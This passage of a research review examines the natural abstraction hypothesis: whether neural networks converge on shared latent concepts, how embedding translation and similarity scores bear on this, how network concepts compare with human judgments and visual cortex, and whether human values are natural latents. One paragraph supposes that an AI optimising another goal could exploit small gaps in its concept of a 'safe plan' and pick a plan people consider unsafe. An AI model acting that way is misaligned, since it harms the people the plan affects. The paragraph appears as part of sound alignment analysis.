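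With the best vision model, this method matched 80% of the categories correctly on one dataset and 100% on another, compared with 10% for random guessing. However, the result depends on averaging, which removes most of the detail within a category. Matching also gets harder with more categories. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected sets of categories that the two models already arranged similarly, and accurate matches were still mostly limited to sets of fewer than 40.

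Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and translated the embeddings of individual texts from one model to another. They gave two text models a million passages each, with none in common, and trained a translator called vec2vec on the resulting embeddings. The training had three main requirements: a second network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, translating an embedding there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve the similarities between texts. Removing any one of these requirements made the translator useless.

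Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether it was closer to the correct text's embedding than to those of 8,191 other texts. When the two models came from different base networks, this was true for 82–100% of texts, depending on the pair of models. The translation theorem doesn't limit how hard a translation is to compute, but in this experiment a fairly small network learned one without training on any matching pairs of embeddings.

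However, the translator had an important advantage because both sets of passages came from the same dataset of questions and Wikipedia text. Accuracy held up fairly well on tweets, but on medical records it fell to between 1% and 60% for pairs of models with different base networks. For one pair, translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the correct embeddings, where 1 means the same direction, but only 1% of them were closer to the right record's embedding than to any other. Medical records resemble one another, so a translation can be close to the right embedding and even closer to many wrong ones.

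Other studies have looked for shared parts inside networks. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple adjustable layer, then check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues describe several successful cases, including a vision model joined to a language model. They also describe a 2023 study of "Rosetta Neurons", single neurons that respond to the same visual pattern in a range of vision models. These neurons are closer to shared concepts than a similarity score is, because they identify particular features. But finding them doesn't show how much of each network has no match.

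Networks that perform equally well may rely on different features. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examined 18 small vision networks and found that accuracy on ordinary images was not enough to determine which variables a network used. In one comparison, the researchers' intended explanation was wrong for 32% of small changes to the image.

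### What a similarity score measures

A similarity score compares two networks' representations of a set of items. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on how one latent relates to two observables. A score can therefore be high when both conditions fail, and it can be low when two networks share a perfect natural latent. The machine that prints same-coloured pairs of tickets provides an example of each case.

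Suppose two networks are given the first ticket and represent only its 30-bit serial number, in exactly the same way. Their similarity is 1 on any measure. But the serial number doesn't explain the colour that the two tickets share, so the mediation error is 1 bit. The second ticket gives no information about the first one's serial number, so the redundancy error is 30 bits.

Suppose both networks represent colour clearly, but one also represents the first half of the serial number and the other the second half. Among 1,024 tickets, half of them red, a red ticket's ten nearest neighbours in each network are ten of the 511 other red tickets. Since unrelated digits determine which ten, the expected score is 10/511, or about 0.02. This is only twice the chance level, even though both networks contain the exact natural latent and it is easy to read from either.

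With 15 million tickets, the score for ten neighbours would fall to about one in a million, but it would stay at 0.02 if k were always 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern: scores collapsed when they used a fixed number of neighbours and held steady when they used a fixed percentage. The collapse is therefore strong evidence against a single shared representation, but much weaker evidence against shared natural latents, which exclude information found in only one observable.

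The real networks seem to agree on more than a few broad groups. A score of 0.135 on 1,024 items is roughly what two networks would get if they sorted the items into the same 14 equal groups and agreed on nothing else. Such networks would score about 0.00001 on 15 million items, far below the measured 0.008. Some of the difference may come from repeated pictures, since most of the surviving matches that Koepke and colleagues illustrate are near-duplicates.

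Comparisons between a vision model's representations of pictures and a language model's representations of their captions come closest to testing redundancy. If the two representations were exactly equal for every pair, the picture or the caption alone would determine the shared representation, as redundancy requires. But measured similarity is far from perfect, and an average similarity score doesn't limit how many bits of uncertainty about the representation remain when only the picture or the caption is known. Even a perfect match wouldn't test mediation, because both networks might leave out something else that pictures and captions share.

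*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that a correlation between two networks' representations doesn't establish what either representation is about, and that finding this out requires examining what the representation does within the whole system.

### Direct tests of the two conditions

A direct test would begin with two observables, such as two photographs of a room from different angles, and a candidate variable Λ inside a network. Researchers could estimate the mediation error by training one model to predict the second photograph from Λ alone and another to predict it from Λ and the first photograph, then taking the difference between their losses in bits. To test redundancy, they could train a model to predict Λ from each photograph separately. If Λ takes a limited number of values, the model's average loss can't be lower than the true conditional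 entropy, so a small loss would be good evidence of redundancy. A large loss might only mean that the model was poor. The mediation estimate is less reliable because it subtracts one imperfect loss from another.

Few tests like this exist. Wentworth, Lorell and contributors to their bounties have done numerical work with coins, dice and small probability tables. Conklin and colleagues' measurements on language models come closer, but they covered only a few tokens at a time. *Elementary Condensation* scored features from real networks, but to test a different theory. In an informal experiment, Wentworth translated features between image-generating networks trained on the same data. The experiment went well, which supports convergence under favourable conditions.

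Results such as vec2vec show that some networks' representations are easy to translate, but researchers haven't established that the translatable parts are natural latents. Those parts could be easy to translate for other reasons. This leaves a gap in the argument from the theorems to shared concepts.

### Shared data and shared design

One such reason is that people made the training data. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that a system that has to predict English captions for pictures must learn to represent pictures in terms of English concepts. Two such systems would agree even if those concepts were peculiar to humans.

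Huh and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. The vision models that aligned best with language models were versions of CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. Their alignment fell after further training to sort pictures into categories. Captions aren't essential, though, because the model that did best in the ten-category matching test had learned from pictures alone. But people had taken and selected those pictures, and people tend to photograph things they have words for.

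Shared design is another possible cause of similarity between networks. Three of the text models that Jha and colleagues tested were built on BERT, an early language model. Even without translation, an embedding from one of these models could be matched to another's embedding of the same text at least 99% of the time. The most likely reason is that the models began with similar weights, so the translator's success on these pairs is weak evidence of convergence. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers favour systems that reason like people and designs that suit existing computer chips, which could make networks more alike than they need to be.

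Some similarity comes from the inputs. Schnaus and colleagues measured how similarity fell as they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions. It fell steadily for trained networks. It also fell steadily for untrained networks and raw pixels, though both started from a much lower level. Pictures of related things often have similar colours, such as the green backgrounds behind many animals, and a random network roughly preserves the distances between pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain alignment, because a representation also depends on the input data. Any study of convergence therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline.

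The most useful evidence against the shared-data explanation comes from scientific models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical formulas written as text, while others took atomic positions or protein sequences. Their representations were significantly aligned and became more alike as the models' performance improved.

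People don't decide how atoms behave, so this convergence can't come entirely from human writing and photography. People may still contribute to it, because chemists chose which molecules to include and invented the notation for them. Many of these models also learn to predict the same quantities, such as the forces between atoms, and a shared target can make networks similar whether or not it reflects a natural latent. The evidence is about concepts from chemistry and physics, where defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis have always had their best examples.

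The explanations can also be true together. If people have words for trees because trees are natural latents, then a network that learns about trees from human text is learning a natural abstraction indirectly. To find out whether it would have learned the concept without that text, researchers need to test natural concepts that have no name and named concepts that aren't natural.

### Separating the explanations

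A simulated world could provide both. Suppose every object in it has 20 yes/no features, shown as random visual patterns so that no network design favours any of them. Two cameras photograph each object at different times. Ten features, chosen at random, stay the same between the photographs, and the other ten take new random values. If everything else in each photograph is independent noise, the ten lasting features together are an exact natural latent with an entropy of 10 bits.

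The researchers would then invent names for five of the lasting features and five of the changing ones, and write captions for the first photograph using only those names. All the networks would learn to predict the second photograph from the first, and some would also learn to predict the caption. The networks would have different designs and starting weights, and each would see its own sample of objects. For every feature, the researchers would measure how much more easily a simple classifier could read it from trained networks than from untrained ones.

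| Source of convergence | Features the networks would share | Change that would remove the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural latents | Lasting features, named or not | Making those features change between photographs |
| Human descriptions | Named features, lasting or not | Removing the captions |
| Shared design | The same patterns in every version of the world | Comparing networks with different designs |

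If there were several causes, the experiment would measure how much each contributed. The five unnamed features that last between photographs are the most important, because neither captions nor a shared design would lead different networks to represent those features in particular. If networks of different designs shared them even without captions, and stopped sharing them when the features no longer lasted between photographs, that would be strong evidence that natural latents are a cause.

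The researchers would also know every probability in this world, so they could check their estimates of the mediation and redundancy errors against exact values. They could then use the same methods on footage from unattended cameras, where nobody has chosen what to film or knows the natural latents in advance.

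## Whether human concepts match those of trained networks

Trained networks could agree with one another and still differ from people, so the claim that humans and AIs share concepts needs separate evidence. People and a network agree coarsely if they sort things into the same broad categories, such as birds and furniture. They agree finely if they also draw the boundaries of those categories in the same places and consider the same members typical. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

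### Similarity judgments

Psychologists often study concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. One collection contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. An algorithm can search for a small set of dimensions that predicts the answers, such as how round or food-related an object is.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the same task to VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of 20 million sets of three pictures, they paired the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. People's answers produced 68 dimensions and the network's produced 70. Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, while more of the network's were about appearance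 or a mixture of the two. Four other vision networks showed the same visual bias.

Networks that learn from text seem to match people more closely on this task. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes work by Du and colleagues, who collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision and found that the dimensions underlying each model's choices closely matched people's. But those models learned from human writing, so the match may reflect shared data.

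In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues looked for what makes a language model's concepts match people's. They asked 77 open language models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects and 35,000 questions per model. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following people's requests, matched people's answers significantly better, while size made little difference. Instruction tuning may bring a model's concepts closer to ours, or it may only make the model better at answering questions about concepts it already had. The results can't distinguish these explanations because Studdiford and colleagues compared answers rather than activations.

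People and models can also give different answers when their concepts match. A few examples in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) suggest that language models more often judge similarity by type and match "cat" with "rat", while people sometimes judge by association and match "cat" with "meow", even though they know what a rat is.

The best evidence on whether networks converge on human concepts comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues' *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They used 22,248 pictures to describe each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions, and scored each dimension by how closely it recurred in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped pictures by what they showed,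 such as animals or food.

The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's odd-one-out choices 42% of the time, and the other half did so 37% of the time. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The more widely shared dimensions therefore match human concepts better, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference is small. The less shared dimensions also contributed just as much to each network's own pattern of similarities. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the models suit tasks people find useful and that the pictures show everyday objects, so the human choice of tasks and pictures may still explain some of the agreement.

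### Categories and typical cases

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested coarse and fine agreement separately. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They then clustered the items using the embeddings of more than 40 language models.

The clusters matched people's categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

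Typicality matched much less well. Shani and colleagues tested whether more typical members of a category, such as "robin" for "bird", had embeddings closer to that of the category name. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2, and the layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer. This is good evidence that typicality doesn't shape the overall arrangement of the embeddings, but weaker evidence that the models lack the information, because a classifier might recover typicality from their activations even when distances between embeddings don't reflect it.

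They also concluded that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, which would count against the argument that limited bandwidth pushes minds towards natural latents. But their measure gives tighter clusters of embeddings better scores, and the clustering algorithm works by making clusters tight. The measure also doesn't include a second observable for the categories to help predict, so it doesn't test whether human categories are economical summaries in the way natural latents are.

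### How fine the agreement must be

The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that people and networks share approximately the same concepts, so agreement only on broad categories such as "animal" and "furniture" would not be enough to support it. Wentworth also claims that natural abstractions are discrete, which implies that a capable network that has learned about trees should have the same concept of a tree as people do.

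Wentworth, however, allows learners to differ slightly at the edge of a cluster, so the hypothesis doesn't require identical boundaries. It also doesn't require learners to agree on which cases are typical. If a latent records only whether something is a bird, two minds can share it exactly and still disagree about whether robins are more typical than penguins. Shani and colleagues' typicality result is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, though a score of 0.55 is consistent with considerable disagreement about the categories themselves.

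Alignment may require closer agreement between human and AI concepts than the hypothesis does. Suppose an AI's concept of a safe plan matches people's for 99.9% of plans. In a search through a million plans, the two concepts will differ on about a thousand. If the AI chooses whichever plan best achieves some other goal among those it classes as safe, it may well choose one that people would consider unsafe.

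### Networks and visual cortex

Researchers can compare activity inside a brain with activity inside a network. They show pictures to a macaque and record from neurons in its inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps it recognise objects. They then give a network the same pictures, fit a weighted sum of its activations to each neuron's responses, and test the fit on new pictures.

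The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a disagreement between neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether models that predict brain activity also explain how the brain works. In a related essay, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), Mineault concludes that networks are not converging on the brain's representations. If they were, Mineault argues, neuroscientists could just wait for AI to improve. But networks explain only about half of the variance in the responses of inferior temporal (IT) neurons, and scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years.

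Mineault cites two studies of whether better networks are more brain-like. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. As computation increased, the match with neurons levelled off at 0.48 out of a possible 1. The match with behaviour, meaning how far the networks mixed up the same objects as primates did, kept rising. Their fitted curve for behaviour approaches perfect agreement, but each halving of the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

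Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that networks predicted IT neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, rose to about 70%. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The network that best matched these marks captured about half of their variance, and more accurate networks did worse because they relied on other features, such as background textures and watermarks.

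The two studies' results on behaviour are compatible, because a network can confuse the same objects as a person while relying on different parts of the picture. But a network that relies on the background agrees with people only while objects appear against their usual backgrounds, and may fail when they don't.

### What the brain can't predict

Researchers usually test how well a network's activations predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar also used the neurons to predict the network's activations. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 images that included outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The networks predicted the neurons much better than the neurons predicted the networks. Predictions between two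 monkeys were equally good in both directions, so the asymmetry isn't just a product of the method.

The translation theorem allows Bob's latent to contain any amount of information that Alice's lacks, so this asymmetry isn't evidence against it. A network could have many features that the brain lacks and still contain every human concept. The half of the neurons' variance that networks can't predict is a bigger problem, because alignment requires translating the AI's variables into ours. But that half may not be conceptual. To find out, researchers could show monkeys two different photographs of each object and check whether the part of the neural response that networks can't predict is the same for both. If it is, the networks probably lack something the brain represents about the object itself.

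Training can change how much a network has in common with the brain. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained networks to concentrate the variation in their activations in fewer directions. The share of the network's variance that IT neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. But the network became worse at predicting the neurons, and the reported scores imply that it explained only about a third of the neurons' variance after training. The network lost some features that the brain lacks without gaining the brain's features that it was missing.

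Robustness may matter more. Mineault notes that neurons predict a network's activations better after adversarial training, which teaches the network to resist tiny image changes that would otherwise fool it. In Linsley and colleagues' study, the network that best matched people's marks had also undergone adversarial training. Both results fit Wentworth's conjecture that minds converge because robust solutions use natural abstractions. They also suggest that ordinary training doesn't reward robustness enough.

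### Whether human values are natural latents

None of these studies tested moral concepts. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind people's similarity judgments, including "weapon-related or danger-related" and "valuable or precious". But these dimensions describe objects, and a network could group guns with knives without any concept of when it is wrong to use them. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words, which are closer to moral concepts but still aren't about values.

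In discussing *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth compared human values to trees. Evolution made both enormously complicated, but he argued that "human values" summarises what we can learn about distant people's values from one person's, just as "tree" summarises what we can learn about distant trees from one tree. He later narrowed his claim to the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and said he was agnostic about whether values themselves are natural abstractions. He thinks niceness and cooperation are better candidates, but isn't confident about them either.

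By analogy with trees, the observable X1 could be the choices and moral judgments of one large group of people, and X2 those of another. Groups work better than individuals because one person may be unusual, just as one flip of a coin reveals little about its bias.

The natural latent depends on which groups one compares. Suppose everyone shares three independent yes/no values, and members of each culture share two more that vary independently between cultures. The natural latent contains all five values for two large groups from the same culture, but only the three that everyone shares for groups from different cultures. Both latents are natural, and the mathematics doesn't determine which an AI should follow. This is a version of Steiner's objection that there are too many natural abstractions.

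*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tries to narrow the choice to the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful AI to optimise. That may be the right target, but nobody has observed a fully informed person's judgments. Showing that this definition satisfies the redundancy condition would therefore take a further argument that people's actual judgments reveal their informed ones.

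Wentworth partly agrees with Yudkowsky that values depend on how the mind that holds them works, since he accepts that the human versions of niceness and cooperation may be natural only in a world of mainly human minds. One commenter compared values to the shape of the human body. Unlike a sphere, it is a shape aliens would probably never think of by themselves, but they would soon form a concept of it if they dealt with people. An AI could learn about human values the same way, which would help designers find those values inside it but wouldn't make it share them.

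As a quick test of whether an idea is a natural abstraction, Wentworth also asks whether people can usually grasp it from a few examples without a formal definition. He thinks human values pass, but evolutionary fitness may not, because people usually misunderstand it without the definition. A reader replied that people can feel they have grasped something impossible. For example, a voting rule that meets several obvious standards of fairness sounds like a clear idea, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule exists. The test also uses only human judges, so it can't show whether a different kind of mind would grasp the idea as easily.

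### Injury and harm

Physical harm is a better candidate than values in general. Let X1 be a scan of someone's leg after an accident and X2 a video of the person trying to walk the next day. You can usually work out from either one whether the leg is broken, and that fact explains much of what the two have in common. Death is an even better candidate, because it is permanent and almost any later observation of the body reveals it. An AI could learn both concepts without knowing anything about human opinion.

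The scan and the video don't determine whether an injury was wrongful. A surgeon's cut and an attacker's cut, for example, may look alike on a scan. The observables for wrongful harm would have to include the circumstances or people's reactions, such as the verdicts of two separate juries who heard the same evidence. Wentworth's narrower claim requires only that concepts like injury and death be natural, and people would still have to specify how much each one matters.

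Researchers could test whether human values are natural abstractions by collecting judgments about thousands of situations from many large groups of people. They would then look for a variable inside an AI that can be recovered from any one group's judgments and that explains what the groups' judgments have in common. The case for natural values would be stronger if the same variable worked for groups of different ages and cultures, and if AIs with different designs learned it without training on moral language. Steiner's view would gain support if every pair of groups produced a different variable, and Yudkowsky's would gain support if AIs that predicted people equally well had no such variable in common.

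A simpler test, for injury, would be to train networks on uncaptioned video of animals, then train a simple classifier to tell from their activations which animals were hurt. The test would include species and kinds of injury absent from the classifier's examples. Success would support Wentworth's narrower claim even if the tests for values failed. If the networks predicted the videos well but the classifier worked only on familiar injuries, that would count against the claim in one of the cases most favourable to it.
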